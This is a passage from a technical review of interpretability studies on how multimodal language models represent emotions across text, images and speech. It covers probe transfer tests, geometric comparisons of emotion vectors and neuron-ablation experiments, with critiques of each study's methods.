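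The main advantage of transfer tests over ordinary decoding is that they are less affected by shortcuts the samples may contain. A probe could learn that joyful photographs are bright, or that one speaker recorded most of the angry clips. Such shortcuts inflate scores within a modality but cannot help much in another, because a sentence has no brightness or speaker's voice.

However, a probe that works across modalities may still be detecting subject matter rather than emotion. If the joyful pictures showed parties and the joyful texts described parties, a probe that detected parties would appear to detect joy. The stories written for the Claude study reduced this risk by covering the same 100 topics for every emotion. An equivalent set of photographs would show the same people in the same places with different expressions.

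Audio clips of speech also contain words. Omni-modal models can transcribe speech, so a clip with sad words could produce much the same activations as the written sentence. A probe's transfer from audio to text would then depend partly on the words rather than the voice. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) shows how much emotional information remains when a recording is represented by tokens selected from a text vocabulary. A probe that received only the frequencies of those tokens identified the speaker's emotion 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for averaged activations from Whisper, a speech-recognition network, and 23.7 per cent for always naming the most frequent emotion. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test recordings, so the probes could not succeed by recognizing voices. But the selected tokens need not be a transcript and may also reflect tone, so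 the result does not show how much of the emotional information came from the words.

Recordings in which actors speak the same sentences in every emotion would remove this doubt. Wang and colleagues used such recordings, from the RAVDESS collection, in their steering experiments, but they trained their probes on their own set of 375 samples. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) separates the words from the voice by asking about each in its own question, which matters most when the two conflict.

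Transcribed speech cannot explain transfer from images to text, though writing in the pictures could cause a similar problem. Probes transferred from images to text as well as they did from audio to text, so transcription is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Transfer between separate encoders

Other work tests transfer between separate encoders instead of within one language model. *CLEP-DG* (2025) trained a linear emotion classifier on text embeddings and applied it to speech embeddings. The classifier could be expected to transfer because contrastive training had already pulled matching text and speech embeddings together. An omni-modal model trained only to produce correct output isn't directly trained to align the two.

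Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, reports some of the highest scores for cross-modal sentiment. For each of several encoders, he averaged the activations for nine emotion categories and used the direction along which the nine averages varied most as a valence axis. For brain recordings, this direction resembled arousal, so he fitted the axis to valence labels instead. He then trained a classifier on sentences labelled positive or negative and tested it on other kinds of input. It reached an AUC of 0.961 on images, 0.764 on environmental sounds and 0.828 on brain recordings. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random pleasant example above a random unpleasant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

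These scores do not measure transfer in the sense used here. Radwan's classifier has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and converts an example's position x on the valence axis into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

For any positive a and any b, p rises with x, so the classifier leaves the order of the examples unchanged. AUC depends only on that order, so training the classifier on text, sound or brain recordings must give the same AUC for images. Radwan's table lists 0.961 in all three cases. That score comes from the image axis, which he built from images already sorted by emotion. The study therefore shows that one can decode valence from each encoder separately.

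One of Radwan's baselines is a real transfer test. He trained a classifier on all 768 of CLIP's text features and applied it to images, where it reached an AUC of 0.771. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so some transfer is unsurprising. The score is not directly comparable with the 0.853 for valence in Qwen2.5-Omni, which is an accuracy, but both results indicate that the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant transfers between text and another modality.

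### Information that is present but not used

A probe can transfer perfectly even if the model doesn't use the shared information to answer a question or choose a tone. Wang and colleagues tested for such use at the last layer, where transfer into text was strongest, by adding a vector for joy while the model wrote. The probability of joy in the resulting text rose by 0.02, the same amount as with a random vector. The same method had a large effect at earlier layers.

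Radwan found a similar gap in text models. He could decode valence in four families of language models, but while adding the valence axis changed the sentiment of the output in Llama and Mistral models, it had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma models.

Radwan also removed the valence axis from the activations of three language models at every layer, then used a probe trained on the unaltered activations to classify sentences as positive or negative. The probe's accuracy fell by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, compared with at most 0.88 points when he removed random directions. He interprets this as causal evidence, but the experiment only shows that the probe depended on the axis. Because he did not test the models' own answers, it is unclear whether the models depended on it too.

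Pushing a model's activations along a direction that a probe can read can also fail by breaking the model's output. In *What is written in the activations, and what happens when you push* (2026), LAION, an organization that publishes open datasets and models, trained probes on the activations of a speech-generating model while it followed real recordings. The probes could recover voice quality almost completely, but adding the corresponding directions during generation made the output break down at every strength the researchers tried. The pushes may have been too strong or in the wrong place, so this result does not prove that the model ignores those directions.

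Failure to transfer is equally hard to interpret, because a linear probe tests one format and a model could convert two different formats into the same answer at a later layer. Only interventions can show whether a representation from one modality affects how the model handles another. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) reports such an effect for individual neurons, and Xing and colleagues report one for emotion vectors, even though their text and image vectors point in quite different directions.

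## Geometric comparisons: are emotions arranged alike across text and images?

Geometric comparisons examine the distances among emotion vectors as well as the vectors' directions, so they can show that a model arranges emotions alike in text and images even when a probe fails to transfer between the two.

Xing and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using three open vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3). These models accept text and images but not sound. In all three, the text and image vectors for the same emotion pointed in quite different directions, but in most comparisons the six emotions were arranged similarly relative to one another in text and images.

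### Seven sources of stories and pictures

Xing and colleagues assembled a collection called CMES (Cross-Modal Emotion Stimuli), with several sources for each modality, to separate the effect of modality from that of content.

| Source | Content | Examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini stories | Stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-Max stories | Stories by Qwen3-Max | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-VL stories | Stories by Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models under study | 1,200 |
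| AffectNet | Photographs of real faces | 3,000 |
| RAF-DB | Photographs of real faces | 281 to 500 |
| Synthetic portraits | Faces made by Qwen-Image, an image generator | 3,000 |
| Synthetic scenes | Emotional scenes made by Qwen-Image | 3,000 |

Every source covers Ekman's six emotions and a neutral class. The prompt for each synthetic scene specifies a topic and an emotional atmosphere, so the setting has to convey the emotion without relying on a facial expression.

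The researchers computed the vectors at about two-thirds of each model's depth, using the formula given earlier for v(sad). This gave six vectors for each of the 21 combinations of model and source. The formula subtracts each source's own average, which removes any constant offset between stories and pictures.

To check that the image vectors represent emotion, the team ranked 3,999 new AffectNet photographs by their similarity to each vector. Among the top 50 for happiness, 84 to 92 per cent showed happy faces, depending on the model. The figure was 54 to 58 per cent for surprise and 38 to 60 per cent for anger, compared with about 12.5 per cent for a random selection. When the team used the vectors to classify photographs in Qwen3-VL, the best-matching vector gave the right emotion for 51.4 per cent of them, slightly more than the 47.6 per cent the model got right when asked directly.

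Image vectors can still contain accidental features of a dataset. The team passed each vector through the model's output layer to see which words it made more likely. Halfway through Qwen3-VL, the anger vector from AffectNet made Chinese tokens for a suit and for "father and son" more likely. At the layer used for the comparisons, it made "brutal" more likely and "happy" and "joy" less likely.

### Valence is more stable than arousal

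Pictures, like stories, produce a structure with a few dominant axes. The first principal component accounted for 30 to 46 per cent of the variation among the six vectors, and the first two together accounted for 55 to 75 per cent. Six vectors can differ from their average along at most five directions, so evenly spread variation would give each component 20 per cent.

Xing and colleagues correlated the emotions' positions on the first component with human valence ratings and their positions on the second with arousal ratings. Across the 21 sets of vectors, the median correlation was 0.90 for valence and 0.58 for arousal. Each correlation rests on only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation passed 0.8 against at least one of two collections of human ratings in 14 of the 21 sets for valence, but in only four for arousal.

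Arousal results were weak for some sets of stories as well as some sets of pictures. Averaged over the three models, the correlation with arousal was 0.28 for the Qwen3-Max stories and 0.80 for the Qwen3-VL stories, while for pictures it ranged from 0.22 for synthetic portraits to 0.89 for RAF-DB. Van der Ben and colleagues had also found that arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. So if the arousal axis from one set of stories doesn't match the axis from one set of photographs, the change of modality may not be the cause.

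### Comparing all six emotions at once

The first two components leave out 25 to 45 per cent of the variation, so the team also compared complete sets of vectors with two measures. Both depend only on how the vectors within each set relate to each other, not on the set's overall orientation.

The first, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), begins with a six-by-six table of dot products for each set, after subtracting the set's average. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such tables. If V and W are matrices whose rows are the six centered vectors of each set,

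CKA(V, W) = ‖WᵀV‖² / (‖VᵀV‖ · ‖WᵀW‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating either set leaves the result unchanged.

The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks the 15 distances between pairs of emotions in stories and in photographs, then correlates the two rankings. Jeong used the same kind of correlation to compare text models. RSA falls if disgust and anger are the closest pair in stories but one of the farthest apart in photographs.

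| Comparison | Pairs of sets | Median CKA | CKA range | Median RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, different models | 21 | 0.99 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.95 |
| Same model, different sources | 63 | 0.90 | 0.69–0.98 | 0.66 |

A CKA of 0.90 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because unrelated sets of six vectors also score high. Six random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so they form a nearly regular arrangement, which resembles any other fairly regular one. The variance shares that Xing and colleagues list imply that six random vectors would score about 0.88 against Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors. Shuffling the emotion labels would give an average score of about 0.76 between the AffectNet vectors and those from the Qwen3-Max stories. The actual score for that pair was 0.93, so the match is real but much smaller than a comparison with zero suggests.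 RSA is easier to interpret because its expected value under shuffled labels is near zero. It was 0.61 for the same pair.

The agreement between models is much closer, probably because the models receive the same examples. An emotion vector is an average over examples, so two models that receive the same 3,000 angry faces average over the same expressions, ages and camera angles, while one model that receives angry faces from two collections averages over different ones. InternVL3.5 builds on a language model from the Qwen3 family, so it is not fully independent of Qwen3-VL, but pairs that include Ministral-3 also agree closely. A study with one text source and one image source could therefore mistake a difference between collections for a difference between modalities.

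The match between stories and faces also depends on which photographs are used. When the researchers kept only the AffectNet photographs that Qwen3-VL had classified correctly, RSA between its image vectors and its Qwen3-Max story vectors rose from 0.61 to 0.86. Random selections of the same size averaged 0.64. The same photographs raised RSA from 0.60 to 0.77 for InternVL3.5 but made no difference for Ministral-3. Some of the mismatch in Qwen3-VL and the related InternVL3.5 therefore comes from photographs that are ambiguous, mislabelled or hard for Qwen3-VL to recognize. However, the selection also favors a match, because it removes the faces that Qwen3-VL interprets differently from their labels.

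### Why RAF-DB differs

Most of the disagreement between sources involves RAF-DB. Within each model, RAF-DB's median RSA with the other six sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among those six. All 18 pairs that scored below 0.4 included RAF-DB.

Disgust and fear account for most of this. With AffectNet, disgust lies closer to anger and fear closer to surprise, which are also the pairs people tend to confuse in faces. With RAF-DB, disgust lies closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. The pattern appeared in all three models, and their RAF-DB vectors agreed with each other at 0.87 to 0.93, so it comes from the photographs rather than from one model.

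In the retrieval test, only 6 to 16 per cent of the 50 RAF-DB photographs most similar to the disgust vector showed disgust, compared with 66 to 80 per cent for AffectNet. Happy faces made up 32 to 46 per cent of the 50 RAF-DB photographs, roughly their share of the whole RAF-DB test set. But the RAF-DB vectors do carry information about disgust. Used as a six-way classifier, they identified 48 to 60 per cent of the disgusted faces in RAF-DB, a higher rate than the AffectNet vectors achieved on AffectNet photographs.

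RAF-DB is much smaller, but its size is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. Random AffectNet subsets of 377 faces per class, well within RAF-DB's range, matched the story vectors about as well as the full set did. Xing and colleagues suggest that the two datasets emphasize different visual forms of the same labelled emotions, but they did not identify which facial features are responsible. The label "disgust", for example, can cover both a nose wrinkled at a smell and a lip curled at a remark.

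### Different directions, partly matching arrangements

Within one model, text and image vectors share a coordinate system, so their cosine similarity is meaningful without alignment. Averaged over the six emotions, the similarity ranged from 0.15 to 0.31 across the 36 comparisons between a story source and an image source, which corresponds to angles between 72 and 81 degrees.

Xing and colleagues used a leave-one-emotion-out test to find out whether a rotation could bring the story and face sets together. The test is like turning one hand-drawn map until five of its towns lie over the same five towns on another, then measuring how close the sixth town comes to its match.

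1. Set aside one emotion, such as fear.
2. Find the rotation (or reflection) that brings the other five story vectors as close as possible to the five matching face vectors.
3. Apply it to the story vector for fear and compute the cosine similarity with the face vector for fear.
4. Repeat with each emotion set aside in turn, and average the six results.

Testing the rotation on an emotion left out of the fitting is essential. When the researchers fitted and tested the rotation on the same six emotions, text and image vectors reached a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.98, but replacing the image vectors with random directions still gave 0.86. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable angles, so it can bring almost any six vectors close to any other six. In the leave-one-emotion-out test, random directions scored 0.00.

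The team then shuffled the emotion labels of one set 500 times and repeated the whole procedure after each shuffle. A comparison passed if its real score was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

| Comparison within one model | Cosine before rotation | Held-out cosine | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with other stories | 0.60–0.71 | 0.59–0.73 | 9 of 9 |
| Pictures with other pictures, without RAF-DB | 0.30–0.68 | 0.39–0.66 | 9 of 9 |
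| RAF-DB with other pictures | 0.34–0.65 | 0.27–0.43 | 9 of 9 |
| Stories with pictures, without RAF-DB | 0.16–0.31 | 0.29–0.53 | 27 of 27 |
| Stories with RAF-DB | 0.15–0.26 | 0.08–0.21 | 4 of 9 |

For stories and the three image sources other than RAF-DB, the rotation increased the similarity in all 27 comparisons. So the arrangement of five emotions in text helps predict where the sixth lies in images. The prediction is rough, since even the best score, 0.53, corresponds to an angle of 58 degrees. With RAF-DB, the rotation made the match worse in eight of nine comparisons, as expected when disgust and fear have different neighbors. Three of the four comparisons that passed used the Gemini stories.

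The table also shows that changing the modality affects the directions of the vectors beyond the effect of changing the source. Almost all cosines between stories and pictures were below the lowest cosine between two picture sources, and no two story sources had a cosine below 0.60. Still, two picture sources can differ in direction almost as much as stories and pictures do. In Ministral-3, for example, real faces from AffectNet and synthetic scenes had a cosine of only 0.30.

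The 27 passes are weaker evidence than 27 independent experiments would be, because they reuse three sets of stories, three sets of pictures and the same six emotions. The six vectors aren't independent of each other either. The formula subtracts the average over all six emotions, so before scaling the vectors add up to zero and any five determine the sixth. Shuffled labels are the right control because they keep this property, whereas random directions lack it and are too easy to beat. Six labels have only 720 possible orders, which also limits how strong the statistical evidence from a single comparison can be.

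Vectors with a low cosine similarity can also share a component. If a text vector and an image vector each had a component half its length along the same direction, and the remainders were orthogonal, their cosine would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, about the value observed. The shared component could still be enough for a text vector to influence how the model interprets a face, which Xing and colleagues tested by steering.

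### One concept, two directions

Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found a similar separation for concepts other than emotions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large learned set. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, such as baseball.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate autoencoders on the image and text embeddings of CLIP and three similar models. They then used captioned images to find image and text units that became active together. The activations of one pair, which responded to baseball, had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of the two units' directions was only 0.58. The cosine similarity was 0.50 for a pair that responded to policemen. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but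 even the most strongly correlated pairs rarely had the same direction.

Lee and colleagues describe this situation with a simple model. A picture and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts z₁, z₂ and so on, but each concept has one direction φ for images and another direction ψ for text:

image = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + …  
text = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + …

They prove that an autoencoder with enough units, trained on both kinds of input, reconstructs them best when φ₁ and ψ₁ have separate units. A researcher who looked only at the units would find one for baseball in pictures and another for baseball in text, and might conclude that the model has two unrelated concepts. Their criticism also applies to the method of Dhimoïla and colleagues, which encourages an image and its caption to activate the same units and so assumes that φ and ψ coincide.

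CLIP produces one vector per image or caption, so these results may not hold for a language model's residual stream. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) studied the residual stream at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each autoencoder unit, a larger model described what the most activating images had in common, then did the same for the most activating texts. The researchers labelled a unit multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. Of the first 5,000 units, 2,291 were textual, 470 visual and only 132 multimodal.

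The count of 132 depends heavily on how similar the researchers required the descriptions to be. They set the threshold at 0.8, but the count would have been 223 at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9. The descriptions of images may also be less reliable. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained one autoencoder on image patches and text tokens together in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At layer 15, units scored 0.869 for text but 0.492 for images on how consistently they responded to a single concept. Training the autoencoder to treat neighboring, related patches as a group raised the proportion of units with matching visual and verbal explanations by 4.3 per cent at layer 5. Some of the apparent separation between modalities can therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

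None of these three studies measured emotions specifically, but they make the result of Xing and colleagues less surprising, since models that process text and images often seem to represent one concept with different directions.

### From one model to another

Different models' vectors usually don't share coordinates. The 500th number in a Ministral-3 activation is unrelated to the 500th in a Qwen3-VL activation, so the cosine similarity between their vectors for the same emotion was about zero. All seven sources still passed the leave-one-emotion-out test, with held-out cosines of 0.13 to 0.45.

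Xing and colleagues also found a mapping between the two models without using any emotion vectors. They showed both models the same 3,000 pictures from ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, and looked for the rotation R that best converts one model's activations X into the other's activations X′:

choose R to make ‖XR − X′‖ as small as possible

Applying R to Ministral-3's emotion vectors from AffectNet raised their average cosine similarity with Qwen3-VL's vectors from 0.00 to 0.47, while a random rotation gave 0.02. Fitting R on 3,000 neutral faces instead of ImageNet pictures raised the similarity to 0.70. With only 100 pictures, it was 0.14 for ImageNet and 0.38 for neutral faces. The mapped vectors also steered Qwen3-VL.

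This test avoids the main weakness of fitting on five emotions, because 3,000 pictures constrain the rotation much more than five vectors do, and the fitting doesn't use emotion labels. It suggests that the two models represent emotional expressions similarly in relation to other image content.

The mapping works less well for vectors from stories. Applied to Ministral-3's vectors from the Qwen3-Max stories, it gave cosines of only 0.29 when learned from ImageNet and 0.21 when learned from neutral faces. For two related models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the ImageNet mapping reduced the cosine between their story vectors from 0.93 to 0.35, but reduced the cosine between their image vectors only from 0.71 to 0.56. A mapping learned from pictures is accurate only for directions along which pictures vary. The large loss for text suggests that much of a story-based emotion vector lies outside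 those directions, which fits the low cosine similarity between text and image vectors within each model.

### A shared emotion subspace

To combine all their vectors, Xing and colleagues rotated those from the three models into a common coordinate system, again using activations for neutral faces or ImageNet pictures. For each emotion, they averaged the 21 aligned vectors, one for each combination of model and source, into a consensus vector. They then subtracted the average of the six consensus vectors from each one. The resulting vectors span what they call the shared emotion subspace, which has at most five dimensions because the six vectors sum to zero.

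The original vectors had an average cosine of 0.59 to 0.64 with their projections onto this subspace. Some overlap is unavoidable because every vector contributed to the average. If the 21 vectors for an emotion had nothing in common, each would still have a cosine of about 0.22 with their average. The measured values are far higher, but a cosine of 0.6 means only about 36 per cent of a vector's squared length lies inside the subspace.

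A breakdown of the variance gives a similar figure. After alignment by neutral faces, 32.6 per cent of the variance among all the vectors came from differences between emotions that held across models and sources. Modality accounted for 0.3 per cent and model for 0.4 per cent. Subtracting each source's average had already removed nearly all of any shift common to the six emotions, so these small shares do not show that modality is unimportant. Any difference in how text and images represent a particular emotion, such as fear, is counted in the remaining 66.8 per cent, along with all the other differences between sources.

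The team also tested the consensus vectors on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, a model family they had not used to build the vectors. After applying a mapping learned from pictures, they found that the consensus vectors corresponded to Gemma's own emotion vectors in both versions. The common part is therefore not specific to the three models used to build it.

### What six emotions and mostly faces leave out

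Six labels can reveal at most five dimensions of difference, but a study with more varied material found many more. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,180 short videos chosen to evoke emotions. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, was given three videos at a time and picked the odd one out, which implied that the other two were more alike. Llama 3.1, a text-only model, did the same with written descriptions. From 7.1 million choices by Qwen2-VL and 5.5 million by Llama, the researchers computed a list of numbers for each video that best predicted the choices. Prediction accuracy stopped improving at about 30 numbers per video.

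Both models grouped the videos much as people do. The researchers placed each video among 34 emotion categories taken from human ratings, and the right category was among the three nearest for 70 per cent of videos with Qwen2-VL and 72 per cent with Llama. Most of the 30 dimensions corresponded to something that people had rated, and in each model about half combined a category such as horror with a broader quality such as a lack of control. Unlike Llama, Qwen2-VL separated romance from sexual desire.

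This study compares behavior, not activations, so similar choices may come from different internal vectors. The video and text results also come from two different language models, and a written description omits much of what a video shows, so the differences could come from the model, the description or the modality. For the human benchmark in the first version, the researchers used existing ratings to calculate what people would have chosen. For a later version, *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, they collected 30,000 real choices from 100 people. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) also studies outputs, comparing Gemini and GPT models' emotion ratings of videos with human ratings.

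The video results nevertheless show that a test with six emotions is coarse. A model could arrange anger, fear and happiness the same way for text and pictures but distinguish nostalgia from longing in only one of the two, and CMES would not detect the difference.

The images in CMES are also narrow in range, since three of the four sources contain only faces. The two sources with real photographs of faces gave conflicting results. The synthetic scenes are the best check on whether the match extends beyond facial expressions, and they passed all nine comparisons with stories, with held-out cosines of 0.29 to 0.36. But Qwen-Image made each scene from a written prompt that named the emotion, and it was trained on captioned pictures, so the relations among emotions in the scenes could come from language. Real photographs of funerals, accidents and weddings would avoid this problem.

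CMES contains no audio, so these results don't directly show how emotions in voices are arranged. Valence transfers from audio to text in Qwen2.5-Omni, so a match on that axis is plausible, but confirming it would require a leave-one-emotion-out test on several sets of recordings with emotionally neutral words.

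## Neuron tests: do voices and faces use the same units?

The search for units that respond to an emotion in several forms goes back to CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, partly by looking at the pictures that made each one respond most strongly. They found dozens that each responded to a different emotion. One responded to smiles and to the word "joy". Another responded to surprised faces, even when something covered most of the face, and to "OMG!"

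These words were printed in the pictures. Goh and colleagues did not analyze CLIP's text encoder, so the neurons they found combined faces, drawings and printed words within images, not images with sentences given as text. They suggest that such abstract neurons may be a natural result of training an image encoder to match captions. A printed word could also override the rest of a picture. CLIP classified a photograph of a meerkat as an iPod, with 95.5 per cent confidence, when the word "iPod" appeared on it eight times.

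OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, reports finding no San Francisco neuron in CLIP, even though the model could often recognize photographs taken there. A model can spread a concept over many neurons, so failing to find a shared sadness neuron would not show that the model represents sadness in voices and faces separately.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports similar neurons in a language model trained only on text. They responded to particular image content, and changing their activity could remove a concept from the model's caption.

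### Finding emotion-sensitive neurons in speech

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (January 2026), Zhao, Schuller and Sisman looked for emotion neurons in three models that accept speech: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Each neuron in these models' feed-forward networks has a gate, a number that controls how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. The researchers counted a neuron as firing at a token position when its gate was above zero. They selected neurons in four steps.

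1. Ask the model which of five emotions a recording expresses, and keep only the recordings it gets right.
2. For each neuron and each emotion, compute the firing rate, which is the share of token positions at which the neuron fires.
3. Find the emotion with the highest firing rate and subtract the second-highest rate. The difference is the neuron's score for that emotion, and its score for every other emotion is zero.
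4. For each emotion, select the 0.5 per cent of all neurons with the highest scores.

Suppose the angry recordings cover 7,500 token positions and neuron A fires at 4,650 of them. Its firing rate for anger is then 0.62. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Neuron | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Neutral | Sadness | Score for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
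| B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Neuron B fires for anger more often than neuron A does, but it fires almost as often for everything else, so it scores much lower.

In a model with 500,000 neurons, step 4 selects 2,500 for each emotion. It would select that many even if none had much to do with emotion, so the researchers test the selected neurons by switching them off (setting their gates to zero) or amplifying them (multiplying their gates by a number greater than 1).

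On average across three collections of recordings, switching off an emotion's neurons lowered recognition of that emotion by 12 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Recognition of the other emotions rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Amplifying an emotion's neurons raised recognition of that emotion by 2 to 3 points.

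The subtraction in step 3 was essential. When the researchers instead chose the neurons with the highest firing rates and switched them off in Audio Flamingo 3, recognition fell by 34.6 points for the matching emotion and 35.3 for the others. Those neurons mattered for the task in general rather than for any particular emotion.

Neurons selected using one collection of recordings also affected the same emotion in the other collections, though unevenly. Neurons for neutral speech transferred least reliably.

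### Overlap between speech neurons and face neurons

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, from August 2026, the same three researchers and Luqi Sun extended the procedure to faces. They used Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which all accept speech and images. The speech recordings came from the MSP-Podcast collection and the photographs from AffectNet, which Xing and colleagues also used. The five classes were anger, fear, happiness, neutral and sadness.

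To select neurons, the researchers aimed to use 100 correctly recognized examples per emotion in each modality. They tested the interventions on 150 other recordings and 300 other photographs per emotion.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two random selections of 0.5 per cent of the neurons would have a similarity of about 0.0025. If two equally large sets have a similarity of 0.1, each shares 18 per cent of its neurons with the other.

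Speech and face neurons generally overlapped more when they were for the same emotion than when they were for different emotions, where similarity was often near zero. But even for the same emotion, the overlap was small. It was clearest for anger, happiness and sadness in Gemma, for sadness in MiniCPM, and for happiness and sadness in Qwen.

A small overlap can understate how many neurons voices and faces share, because it depends on a strict cutoff. A neuron in the top 0.5 per cent for angry voices and the top 1 per cent for angry faces counts only as a speech neuron, although it responds selectively to both.

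### Switching off one modality's neurons while testing the other

The researchers then switched off the neurons selected from speech while the model classified faces, and those selected from faces while it classified speech. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the emotion that matches the neurons. The last column is the effect of switching off the other modality's neurons divided by the effect of switching off the tested modality's own neurons.

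| Model | Test | Own neurons | Other modality's neurons | Random neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Faces | −25.80 | −18.07 | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Faces | −10.33 | −5.33 | +0.13 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Faces | −10.40 | −7.20 | −1.07 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Speech | −14.94 | −8.54 | −0.40 | 0.57 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Speech | −5.34 | −4.14 | −0.46 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Speech | −11.73 | −7.33 | +0.06 | 0.62 |

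In all six cases, switching off neurons found using the other modality had at least half the effect of switching off the modality's own neurons, and far more than switching off random ones. In Gemma, for example, recognition of the matching facial emotion fell from 60.5 to 42.4 per cent when the researchers switched off neurons they had found using only voices.

The effects of individual neurons need not add up, so a ratio of 0.70 does not mean that voices and faces share 70 per cent of their neurons. For example, if switching off half of the anger neurons were enough to stop a model from recognizing anger, that half alone would have a ratio of 1.

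Transfer can be this strong despite the small overlap for at least two reasons. The few neurons in both sets may have the largest effects, or many neurons outside the overlap may respond to both modalities but miss the cutoff in one. Switching off only the shared neurons, and then only those in the speech set but not the other, would distinguish these explanations, but the published results cover only the complete sets.

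The effects were also fairly specific to the emotion. Switching off the other modality's neurons changed average recognition of the four non-matching emotions by between −0.7 and +1.1 points. In the probe tests on Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, valence and arousal could account for nearly all the transfer between modalities. If the anger neurons encoded only unpleasantness, switching them off should also impair recognition of fear and sadness. However, this average could hide such losses if recognition of happiness improved at the same time, and the detailed results for MiniCPM do include noticeable effects on some non-matching emotions.

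### Speech recognition near chance

The models classified 49 to 64 per cent of faces correctly, but they were much worse at speech. Qwen scored 36.9 per cent, Gemma 35.9 and MiniCPM 27.5, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Some of the "correctly recognized" recordings used to select speech neurons must therefore have been lucky guesses.

A separate multilingual study by the same group breaks down the speech results by emotion for MiniCPM and Qwen. Its averages are identical to those in the study of speech and faces, so both studies probably used the same recordings. MiniCPM had a strong tendency to answer "neutral". It correctly identified 148 of 150 neutral recordings, but only 31 happy ones, 21 angry ones, 4 sad ones and 2 fearful ones. Because it recognized so few fearful recordings, switching off its fear neurons could lower recognition of fear by at most 1.3 points.

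Fearful recordings also made it hard to select neurons. MSP-Podcast has 1,943 such recordings, of which roughly 1,800 remain after setting aside the test examples. If MiniCPM recognizes 1.3 per cent of those, they would yield only about 24 correct answers, well short of 100.

The highest ratio in the table, 0.78, is for MiniCPM on speech. It is based on losses of only 31 and 40 correct answers out of 750 recordings, so it is poor evidence that MiniCPM shares more neurons between speech and faces than the other models do. The results for Gemma on faces are much more reliable, since the model lost 271 correct answers in the test of speech neurons and 387 in the test of face neurons, out of 1,500 photographs.

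### Better recognition or more frequent answers

In the amplification tests, the researchers multiplied the gates by 1.5. In Gemma, amplifying face neurons raised recognition of the matching facial emotion by 16.5 points, and amplifying speech neurons raised it by 6.9. In Qwen, amplifying speech neurons raised it by 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3.0 points from amplifying face neurons.

These gains do not show that the models recognized emotions better. If amplifying anger neurons simply makes a model answer "anger" more often, it will get more angry faces right and more of the other faces wrong. The published averages make it possible to check this. For Gemma's face neurons, accuracy rose by 16.46 points on the matching emotion and fell by an average of 4.55 points on the four others. Since the test has equal numbers of each emotion, the overall change is

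(16.46 − 4 × 4.55) / 5 = −0.35

The same calculation for all twelve combinations of model, test and neuron source gives changes in overall accuracy between −0.35 and +0.71 points. Amplification therefore shifted answers towards the chosen emotion but barely changed overall accuracy.

A result from the January study fits this interpretation. Zhao and colleagues amplified the neurons for all five emotions together, which favors no single answer. If the neurons sharpened the model's perception, accuracy should have risen. When they doubled the gates, accuracy changed by −4.2 to +2.1 points across three models and three collections, and it fell in five of the nine cases.

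The effects of switching neurons off could also come partly from a change in how often the model gives each answer. A model that becomes less likely to answer "anger" will miss more angry faces but mistake fewer other faces for angry ones. In ten of the twelve combinations, average accuracy on the non-matching emotions did rise slightly.

Neurons selected using angry voices made the models more likely to call a face angry. Even if this reflects only a change in answering habits, some of these neurons must affect a representation of anger that the models use for both voices and faces. It is less clear whether the neurons help the models interpret voices and faces or only help them choose an answer afterwards.

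### Emotion or answer

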